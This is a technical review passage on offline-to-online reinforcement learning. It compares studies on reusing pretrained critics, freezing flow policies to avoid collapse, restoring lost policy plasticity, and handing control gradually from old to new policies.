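The pretrained critic brought little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared as training continued. The result was the same for both EXPO and RLPD with 20 updates per step. Three seeds per task could be too few to detect a small benefit, but are probably enough to detect a large one.

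### Values of the wrong policy

Dong and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the values of the base policy and the improved policy. In a made-up example, a robot can pick up a nut by its handle or by its ring. The base policy gets the nut onto the peg 30% of the time from the handle grip and 60% of the time from the ring grip. After fine-tuning, the success rates are 95% from the handle grip and 80% from the ring grip. A perfectly accurate critic for the base policy ranks the ring grip higher, and online training has to reverse that order.

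To test this idea, they measured preference accuracy. For each of $n$ states, they took one action $a_i^{\text{base}}$ from the base policy and one action $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ from an agent that solves the task almost every time, and counted how often the critic gives the second action the higher value:

$$\text{PA}(Q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i, a_i^{\text{ref}}) > Q(s_i, a_i^{\text{base}})\big]$$

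A critic that ranks the two actions at random scores about 50%. The comparison stays within one state, so the level and scale of the values don't affect it. The reference was the average of ten critics from successful agents.

Dong and colleagues gave pretraining the best possible conditions, with a base policy that succeeds almost every time and a critic trained to convergence. Its preferences still differed from those of the reference critics, though not by much. Their unsuccessful attempts to close the gap by maximising value offline took three forms:

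- They trained EXPO's correction network before going online.
- They trained a separate policy to maximise value while staying close to the base policy.
- They used the critic's gradient to adjust the base policy's actions directly.

The mismatch is real, but it doesn't fully explain the result. If the pretrained critic's preferences are close to the right ones, it should still be a better guide than a randomly initialized critic. A simpler explanation is that the new critic catches up quickly, because half of every batch comes from the same demonstrations used to pretrain the other one. Preference accuracy is also harder to interpret when the base policy is nearly perfect. Its actions are often as good as the reference actions, so even an exact critic might not score close to 100%.

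The proposed remedy is Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE), the warm-up with rollouts from several policies. On average, fine-tuning performance with IPE was 1.26 times that with a pretrained critic, and IPE also beat the random critic.

This success supports the explanation that the data lacked variety more than it supports the wrong-policy account. The extra policies add variety, but they imitate the same demonstrations, so there is little reason to expect their values to be closer to those of the improved policy.

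### Pretraining the actor alone

In *Critic-Free Pretraining*, Li and colleagues leave the critic out of offline training altogether:

1. Train a flow policy, which turns random noise into actions in several steps, by imitation for a million updates.
2. Initialise a critic and train it together with the actor on the offline data, usually for 10,000 updates. The actor's loss now rewards high values as well as imitation.
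3. Fine-tune for a million environment steps, with the offline data still in the buffer.

The critic warm-up in the second step takes about 30 seconds on one data-centre GPU. Unlike WSRL's rollout warm-up, it needs no interaction with the environment.

Li and colleagues applied this recipe to four flow-based algorithms, FQL and three methods that choose five actions at a time. The table averages their success rates over the four algorithms, with five tasks in each OGBench domain and five seeds per task:

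| Domain | Reused critic | New critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cubes | 94% | 99% |
| Three cubes | 53% | 64% |
| Four cubes | 59% | 62% |
| Button puzzle | 48% | 61% |
| Scene | 100% | 99% |
| Robomimic, block | 100% | 100% |
| Robomimic, can | 93% | 93% |
| Robomimic, nut | 68% | 67% |

These figures are probably the best scores reached during fine-tuning, because several of the underlying results exactly equal the starting score. Most of the benefit comes from the three-cube and puzzle tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no consistent advantage on Robomimic. They suggest that discarding the critic helps most when the offline and online values differ substantially.

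For three of the algorithms, the comparison also changes the policy, because the usual method trains the actor offline using the critic. QC is the exception. Its actor is trained only to imitate the data, and the critic's values determine which of its proposed actions is taken. With a new critic, QC improved from 40% to 66% on the puzzle and from 62% to 70% with three cubes, but fell from 73% to 72% with four. Discarding the critic can therefore help by itself, but about two thirds of QC's gain on the puzzle came from one of the five tasks, where the success rate rose from 1% to 85%.

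Experiments with the warm-up provide more evidence that offline critic training can do harm. Li and colleagues tried lengths from zero to 100,000 updates. Skipping the warm-up could make online training unstable, but otherwise its length mattered little. However, when the actor only imitated the data during the warm-up, longer warm-ups lowered the critic's average value and generally made fine-tuning worse. In this version, the critic evaluates a policy confined to the dataset's behaviour, much as it does in ordinary offline training.

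A new critic may also help by being optimistic. Suppose each step costs 1 until the task is finished, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The true value of never finishing is −100, while a random network typically outputs values near zero. If the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, the estimate after $k$ updates is roughly

$$-100\,\big(1 - e^{-0.005 \times 0.01 \times k}\big)$$

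or −39 after 10,000 updates. A critic that trained for a million updates would be at −100. The brief warm-up would thus leave untried actions looking better than they are, which encourages the agent to try them. The effect should be weaker for the methods that choose five actions at a time, because their values move back five steps per update. By the same calculation, their estimate would already be at about −91.

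### The 16-state example

In Li and colleagues' grid of 16 states with known values, an agent moves along one-way links. One end state gives a reward of −8 and another gives 12. Other moves usually give a reward of −0.05, with an extra penalty of 1.25 for entering any of three hazardous states, and some shortcuts have their own penalties. The discount factor is 0.97.

The offline data come from a policy that almost always heads for the bad end state. Li and colleagues saved a copy of a critic's initial random weights, then trained the critic on these data for 500 updates. They then trained both the offline-trained critic and the untrained copy for 500 updates on identical batches of online data, with targets from the same near-optimal policy.

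The new critic had the lower error largely because of its starting point. The offline policy's values are mostly negative and the online policy's are mostly positive, so a random critic with outputs near zero starts closer to the online values than the reused critic does. The reused critic could well have the lower error if the dataset led mostly to the good end state. The example also omits the warm-up on offline data, which would have lowered the new critic's values too.

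### Training a second critic

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICML 2025, keep the old critic and add a new one. Their method, OPT, works as follows:

1. Pretrain an actor and a critic offline as usual.
2. Freeze both and collect 25,000 steps with the pretrained policy. Train a new critic for 50,000 updates on the offline data and these steps.
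3. Fine-tune the actor and both critics together. The actor maximises a weighted average of the two values.

The actor's objective in the third step is

$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,\pi(s))$$

The weight $\kappa$ usually rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first 100,000 to 250,000 steps. The old critic guides the actor at first, while the data still resemble the offline dataset, and the new critic gradually takes over.

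During the second step, the new critic's weights $\psi$ minimise

$$L_{\text{off}}(\psi) + L_{\text{on}}\big(\psi - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{off}}(\psi)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ and $L_{\text{on}}$ are the TD losses on offline and online data and $\eta$ is a step size. The second term measures the online loss after a trial step that reduces the offline loss. It favours weights for which learning from the old data also improves the fit to the new data.

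Shin and colleagues report an average improvement of 30% over the underlying algorithms, which were TD3 for locomotion and SPOT for AntMaze and Adroit. SPOT penalises actions that are unlikely under a model of the dataset. The improvement varied widely between datasets. On nine locomotion datasets, the total score rose from 752 to 939, but 88 of those 187 points came from walker2d-random, where TD3 scored 0.1 without the new critic. Excluding that dataset reduces the locomotion gain from 25% to 13%.

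On the three random locomotion datasets, Shin and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 from the beginning, because they judged the old critic too biased to use. OPT amounts to discarding the old critic there. On AntMaze, however, the best results required both:

| Critic that guides the actor | Small and medium mazes (4) | Large mazes (2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old only | 90.8 | 49.0 |
| New only | 95.7 | 45.4 |
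| Equal weights | 97.3 | 67.3 |
| Gradual shift from old to new | 98.5 | 84.4 |

Scores on the large mazes vary so much across the five seeds that the difference between the old and new critics alone means little. The gradual shift has a much larger advantage.

Adding a badly prepared second critic was worse than adding none. On the large mazes, SPOT averaged 64.0 without a second critic. Adding a randomly initialized one lowered this to 17.4, even though its initial weight was only 0.1. Training the new critic on both kinds of data with a plain sum of the two losses gave 7.6. The method therefore depends on its unusual loss as well as on having a new critic.

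OPT helps much less when the underlying algorithm is already stable. Over 19 datasets, RLPD scored a total of 1,855 from scratch. Pretraining the actor and critic raised the total by less than 1%, to 1,871, and OPT raised it another 3%, to 1,926.

### Where the pretrained critic helps

The main evidence for keeping the critic is the ablation of WSRL in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. Agents with no offline data during fine-tuning learned faster with a pretrained critic, particularly on AntMaze.

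Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the broad coverage of AntMaze's data, which is plausible, but AntMaze's critic was also pretrained for longer, with a million updates compared with 250,000 on Kitchen and 20,000 on Adroit. Pretraining also has more to contribute on AntMaze because the reward is distant, and a randomly initialized critic has to propagate the goal's value back through hundreds of steps.

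A randomly initialized critic can fail without offline data. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* compares its method, Q2RL, with IBRL, an earlier method that uses such a critic to choose between the actions of an imitation policy and those of a learning policy. On a real-robot peg-insertion task, IBRL matched Q2RL when the demonstrations were in its replay buffer but never succeeded without them. An untrained critic can assign a high value to a poor action, and the demonstrations help to correct this. However, IBRL eventually learned the simulated pen-twirling task without keeping the demonstrations.

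Q2RL estimates a critic from the imitation policy itself. It runs the policy for some episodes, fits a state value $V$ to the observed returns and sets

$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + \mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s)]\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy. The average of $\log \pi$ over the policy's own actions is $-\mathcal{H}$, so the average of $\hat Q$ is $V$. As in actor-critic alignment, the policy's probabilities determine how the actions rank.

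One copy of $\hat Q$ stays frozen and scores the imitation policy's actions, while a second copy keeps learning and scores the new policy's actions. The robot takes the action with the higher score. In an ablation, replacing the second copy with a randomly initialized critic worked about as well. But the frozen copy still protected the original behaviour, so this isn't evidence that the agent could do without an initial estimate altogether.

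A critic can also be worth keeping if pretraining prepares it for the switch, as de Lara and Shkurti found with SMAC.

### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several conditions at once:

| Study | Offline data during fine-tuning | Policy | Dataset | Critic updates per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Half of each batch | Generative, with small corrections | 10–100 demonstrations | 1 or 20 |
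| Critic-Free Pretraining | In the buffer | Flow | Large OGBench datasets; 300 human demonstrations per Robomimic task | 1 |
| OPT | Balanced replay | Deterministic | Broad and narrow D4RL datasets | 5 on locomotion |
| WSRL | None | Gaussian | Broad on AntMaze, narrower on Adroit and Kitchen | 4 |

The most likely explanation is whether the agent keeps its offline data. If it does, it can train a new critic to recover most of what the old one learned, and the 30-second warm-up suggests that this doesn't take long. If it doesn't, only the pretrained networks retain information from the dataset, and most of the information about rewards is in the critic. Data retention can't be the whole explanation, because WSRL discarded the data in every domain and the pretrained critic helped in only some of them.

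Coverage could account for that remaining difference. A critic can learn more that is useful later from broad data, while a handful of successful demonstrations hardly show which actions are bad. But broad coverage alone isn't enough to make the old critic valuable either. On OGBench, where the datasets contain between 1 million and 100 million transitions, new critics did at least as well on average as old ones when the agent kept the data. The explanation that fits the results best is that a pretrained critic is most useful when its dataset was broad and is no longer available.

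The policy also affects how much damage a random critic can do. EXPO and QC use the critic to choose among actions close to those the pretrained policy proposes, so even a poor critic may lead to a reasonable action. WSRL's Gaussian policy follows the critic's gradient and can move further from the data. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, fine-tuned agents without offline data and found that one with a frozen flow policy kept improving, while a version with a Gaussian policy made no progress. They did not compare pretrained critics with new ones, so their result shows only that conclusions drawn with one type of policy may not apply to the other.

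Update frequency is a less likely explanation. Frequent updates should help a randomly initialized critic catch up with a pretrained one, but Dong and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining even with one update per step. The rest of the update rule may matter more. RLPD uses randomly initialized networks, a large ensemble and batches split evenly between offline and online data. It averaged 93 on the two large mazes where adding a randomly initialized second critic to SPOT badly hurt performance.

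The resets in *The Three Regimes* can't settle the question, because they replaced the actor as well as the critic.

A cleaner experiment would use one maze, one pretrained policy for each dataset and one set of update rules. It would vary three things:

- The critic starts with its pretrained weights, with random weights, or with random weights and 10,000 updates on the offline data.
- The agent either keeps the offline data or discards them after any critic warm-up.
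- The dataset either covers the whole maze or follows a single route, with the same number of transitions and pretraining updates in both cases.

This makes 12 conditions, or 120 runs with ten seeds per condition. If the old critic mainly stores information that a new critic could learn from the dataset, it should have an advantage when the agent discards broad data but not when the agent keeps them. If the main problem is that the old critic estimates the wrong policy's values, it should have little advantage in either case, and least where fine-tuning changes the policy most. Repeating the runs with a flow policy would test whether the answer depends on the type of policy.

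## How much of the drop comes from the policy and not the Q-function?

The studies that discard the critic still take the pretrained policy for granted, but the policy's training can also go wrong online. Nobody has measured what share of the drop each network causes. Their effects are hard to separate because the policy is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic is trained on the policy's actions. The most informative experiments hold one network fixed while the other changes.

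### Freezing the policy while the critic adjusts

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou and colleagues trained only WSRL's critic for the first 10,000 or 30,000 online steps in six environments, then trained both networks. After either delay, performance still dropped once the actor began to learn. The longer delay gave the critic roughly 100,000 updates, at four per step, so the drop is unlikely to come only from a critic that has had too little training on online data.

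The critic could still be responsible, because a frozen policy's rollouts contain little data about alternative actions. Suppose the policy's action is worth 10 and another is worth 3, but the critic rates them 6 and 12. After the freeze, it may rate them 10 and 12. Its estimate for the policy's action is now correct, but the actor will still move to the worse action. Ostrovski and colleagues saw this kind of failure when a learner trained on a frozen agent's games. Zhou and colleagues attribute the temporary drop to the policy having to adapt to unfamiliar states and a changed critic.

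In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) examined how the policy changes during the drop. They pretrained agents with InAC, an offline method that avoids actions outside the data, and fine-tuned them with SAC. After 10,000 updates, when performance had generally fallen, SAC's policy had shifted towards actions that the original critic already rated above the pretrained policy's choices. Agents that stayed with InAC mostly did not shift this way. This suggests that the actor was following errors the critic already had before the switch.

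A poor critic can make a good policy worse. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) paired a moderately good pretrained actor with a random critic, and the actor's performance decayed.

The path from the old policy to the new one may also matter. Wang and colleagues blended a near-optimal offline policy with the policy SAC eventually reached. A blend of 70% old and 30% new scored below 0.3, close to random, and performance approached the optimum only when the new policy's share exceeded about 80%. As with de Lara and Shkurti's reward valleys, training need not follow the straight line between the two policies, so this doesn't prove that the drop was unavoidable.

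### Imitation after the data are gone

Islam and colleagues identify a problem in the policy's loss. Many offline methods train the policy partly by behaviour cloning. If the agent discards the offline dataset, the cloning term makes the policy imitate the agent's own recent actions.

They tested this on 35 OGBench tasks from seven domains, with three algorithms and three seeds per task. Agents trained offline for a million updates, then online for a million steps without the offline data. All three algorithms use a flow policy that learns by imitation:

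- IFQL samples 32 or 64 candidate actions from the flow policy and takes the one with the highest value.
- QC does the same with sequences of five actions.
- FQL trains a second, faster actor to seek high values while staying close to the flow policy.

The flow policy kept imitating the replay buffer in one version and stayed frozen in the other. The critic and FQL's second actor kept learning in both. Freezing the flow policy improved all three algorithms, IFQL most of all, and often brought their performance close to that of agents that had kept the dataset.

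Cloning can turn a temporary error in the critic into a lasting loss. Suppose the flow policy proposes a good action 10% of the time, but the critic underrates it for a while. The agent then rarely takes that action, so the buffer hardly contains it, and cloning might cut its share of the proposals to 0.1%. Once the critic values the action correctly, the chance that it appears among 32 candidates is only $1 - 0.999^{32} \approx 3\%$, compared with $1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%$ if the flow policy had been frozen.

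Islam and colleagues also stopped cloning at different times and measured the final success rate:

| When cloning stops | Two cubes | Ant soccer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Stopping cloning immediately was clearly best, and stopping late still helped. With only three seeds, the differences between the intermediate stopping times may be noise. Islam and colleagues don't name the algorithm they used for these figures, and the size of the effect varies. In a separate test with FQL, agents that never stopped cloning ended at 0 on both tasks, while those with a frozen flow policy reached 0.98 and 0.30.

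Measurements on held-out offline data fit the proposed mechanism. With cloning on, the flow policy's error in reproducing the dataset's actions rose sharply within 100,000 steps, and its proposals became less varied. The critic also became worse at separating transitions from the best and worst fifths of the trajectories. Here the policy's failure damaged the critic through the data that the agent collected, which is the only way cloning can harm it, because IFQL's critic computes its targets without the policy's actions. But some decline on old data would be normal in any agent that specialises, so the gap between the versions with and without cloning is more informative than the decline.

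Experiments contradicted several simpler explanations. Varying the weight of the cloning loss between a tenth and ten times its default did not prevent the collapse, and neither did resetting the optimiser. IFQL with a frozen flow policy kept improving even after Islam and colleagues replaced its critic's loss with an ordinary Bellman loss.

Islam and colleagues tested IFQL and FQL on the two tasks above with a warm-up that filled the buffer with 25,000 transitions from the pretrained policy, five times as many as WSRL collects. The warm-up prevented the collapse even when the agents kept cloning, but agents that also stopped cloning did much better.

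The remedy did not work with simpler policies, such as a Gaussian version of IFQL. ReBRAC, whose policy can represent only one kind of action per state, collapsed with or without cloning. This does not really test freezing, because ReBRAC's actor still follows the critic after the cloning term is removed. FQL's second actor also fell to 0 on both tasks when Islam and colleagues removed the loss that ties it to the frozen flow policy. Both actors collapsed when they followed the critic without an anchor, which points to the critic as the source of the problem. Freezing therefore seems to stop the policy from forgetting and also limit how much a bad critic can change the agent's behavior.

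This may help explain why IQL collapsed on Kitchen even though it has no conservative penalty. IQL's actor also learns by imitation, so without the offline data it could enter the same loop. Nobody has tested this by freezing IQL's policy on Kitchen. CQL's actor has no cloning term, so its collapse needs another explanation.

Freezing the policy also prevented collapse on two Robomimic tasks with human demonstrations, and when a diffusion policy replaced the flow policy. It allowed some improvement after pretraining on deliberately poor data. But with the policy frozen, IFQL and QC can choose only among the actions it proposes. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have to adapt if the environment changes substantially.

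### Policies that have become hard to train

A policy can also lose plasticity and stop learning well from new data. Li and colleagues used this to explain why resetting both networks sometimes helped. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in the actor alone in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*.

They pretrained IQL on a medium AntMaze for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million updates, with 20 seeds. The four versions scored about the same offline. Online, the gains shrank as pretraining grew longer, and agents with one or two million updates hardly improved. Longer pretraining also lowered the fraction of active units in the actor:

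$$\text{FAU} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\frac{1}{H_l}\sum_{n=1}^{H_l} \mathbb{1}\big(h_n^{(l)}(s) > 0\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $H_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $h_n^{(l)}(s)$ is the input to the ReLU of unit $n$ in layer $l$ in state $s$. A unit with a negative input passes back no gradient, so it learns nothing from that state. A value of 0.25 could mean that three quarters of the units are never active and most of the network has stopped learning, but it could also mean that every unit is active in a quarter of the states and can still learn.

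Their remedy, REFIT, moves the policy's behaviour into a new network before online training:

1. Create a new actor with random weights and freeze a random half of the units in each layer.
2. Train the other units for 100,000 updates to match the old policy's actions in dataset states, by minimising $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\|\pi_{\text{new}}(s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(s)\|^2\big]$.
3. Unfreeze all units and fine-tune the new actor with the old critic.

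This lengthened the whole training run by about 6% in a timing test. The next table shows average scores after 300,000 online steps, with five seeds per task:

| Tasks | IQL | IQL with REFIT | Cal-QL | Cal-QL with REFIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntMaze (4) | 61.1 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 87.5 |
| Locomotion (9) | 45.4 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| OGBench (3) | 57.6 | 92.2 | 9.7 | 31.5 |
| All (16) | 51.6 | 69.9 | 52.0 | 62.5 |

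A few tasks account for much of the improvement. IQL's score on one button puzzle rose from 25.3 to 98.6, which accounts for a quarter of its total gain. With Cal-QL, a single cube task accounts for more than a third of the gain, and REFIT lowered the scores on three tasks.

The link between active units and online gains is a correlation from one maze. Longer pretraining also changes the critic, so a worse critic could explain the smaller gains. REFIT is a better test because it replaces only the actor, and it beat ordinary IQL at all four pretraining lengths. This suggests that the pretrained actor's weights limit later learning.

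It is less clear whether inactive units are the reason, because REFIT also shrinks the actor's weights and resets how randomly it acts. Huang and colleagues largely ruled out the extra randomness as the cause, because copying the old policy's standard deviation changed the total over four tasks only from 272.1 to 267.7. But they did not test reactivating units without the other changes. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists growing weights and less varied internal features as rival explanations.

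Most of REFIT's benefit does not depend on its partial freezing. Huang and colleagues compared four starting policies for IQL on six tasks:

| Actor at the start of online training | Average final score |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 60.3 |
| Random weights | 66.9 |
| New network trained to imitate the old policy | 74.2 |
| The same, with half the units frozen during imitation | 78.6 |

Even an actor that had lost all its offline behaviour finished ahead of the pretrained one on average. This fits *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reports that online agents improve if they periodically re-initialise their last few layers and keep their replay buffer.

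These are final scores, so they are weak evidence about the early drop. In another ablation, Huang and colleagues copied the critic into a new network by distillation, with or without the actor, and performance fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning. When they copied only the actor, performance mostly held steady. Evidently, changing the actor's weights causes little drop if the agent's behaviour stays the same, but an imperfect copy of the critic is enough to cause one. Loss of plasticity therefore better explains why agents stop improving than why they suddenly get worse.

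### Handing over control gradually

Jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), from Uchendu and colleagues, can also limit the drop without identifying whether the policy or the Q-function caused it. The old policy acts for the first $h$ steps of each episode, and a new policy finishes it. At first $h$ covers the whole episode, and it shrinks each time the two policies' combined performance passes a threshold, so the new policy learns the end of the task first and then earlier parts.

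Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of 1 each. If the new policy controls only the last 100 steps and fails immediately, the agent loses at most 10% of its return. Restricting the new policy to the last steps protects the agent less when the only reward comes at the end, because one late mistake can lose the entire return.

Uchendu and colleagues designed JSRL to speed up exploration. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with task length under simple random exploration, but only polynomially with a suitable old policy. The old policy must reach the states an optimal policy visits, but it doesn't have to choose the right actions there.

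Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to prevent drops. They fine-tuned agents on three locomotion robots with three datasets each and 15 seeds, and measured degradation as

$$\frac{G_{\text{worst}} - G_0}{G_0}$$

where $G_0$ is the offline policy's return and $G_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return during fine-tuning. Agents that switched from InAC to SAC improved the most in several settings but suffered severe drops, falling to near-random performance on Hopper and Walker2d. Agents that kept InAC mostly avoided the drop but learned slowly.

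JSRL can fall between these extremes, but its threshold needs tuning. A strict threshold worked better when the offline policy was near-optimal, and a looser one when it was mediocre. Finding the right setting would require trial runs in the real environment, which defeats the purpose if drops are costly there. Their method, Automatic Jump-Start, decides as follows:

1. Before going online, use fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the offline policy's value in the starting states.
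2. After each episode, estimate the value of the combined policy, in which the old policy acts for $h$ steps and SAC's policy acts for the rest.
3. If the new estimate is at least as high as the original one, reduce $h$ by $2T/j$, where $T$ is the maximum episode length and $j$ is the planned number of episodes.

With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, each reduction is four steps, so the handover takes at least 250 episodes. The old policy also keeps learning with InAC.

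Automatic Jump-Start degraded only slightly more than InAC and improved more. Its final improvement was similar to SAC's, but it degraded much less. JSRL with its strictest threshold had slightly smaller drops but learned more slowly. Some of the protection comes from giving the new policy very little control. On HalfCheetah, the new policy controlled fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps with expert data but took over quickly with medium data. The handover depends on a learned value estimate, and an overestimate could transfer control too soon.

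Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, consider JSRL's stages too abrupt, so they shorten the old policy's turn more smoothly. For each episode, they draw its length $h$ at random between zero and a maximum that shrinks during training. Because the method is for robot hands that must limit unsafe contact, it also tracks how much of the episode's safety budget remains. The new policy can take over within the first $h$ steps if the old policy's action has too high an expected cost.

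Keeping the old policy as a fallback, which *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests, does not guarantee stability. PEX keeps a frozen copy of the old policy and uses the critic's values to choose between that copy's actions and the new policy's. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, fine-tuning with PEX lowered average performance in every environment outside the Kitchen group. Although the frozen copy retains what it learned offline, PEX will seldom use its actions if the critic overrates the new policy's.
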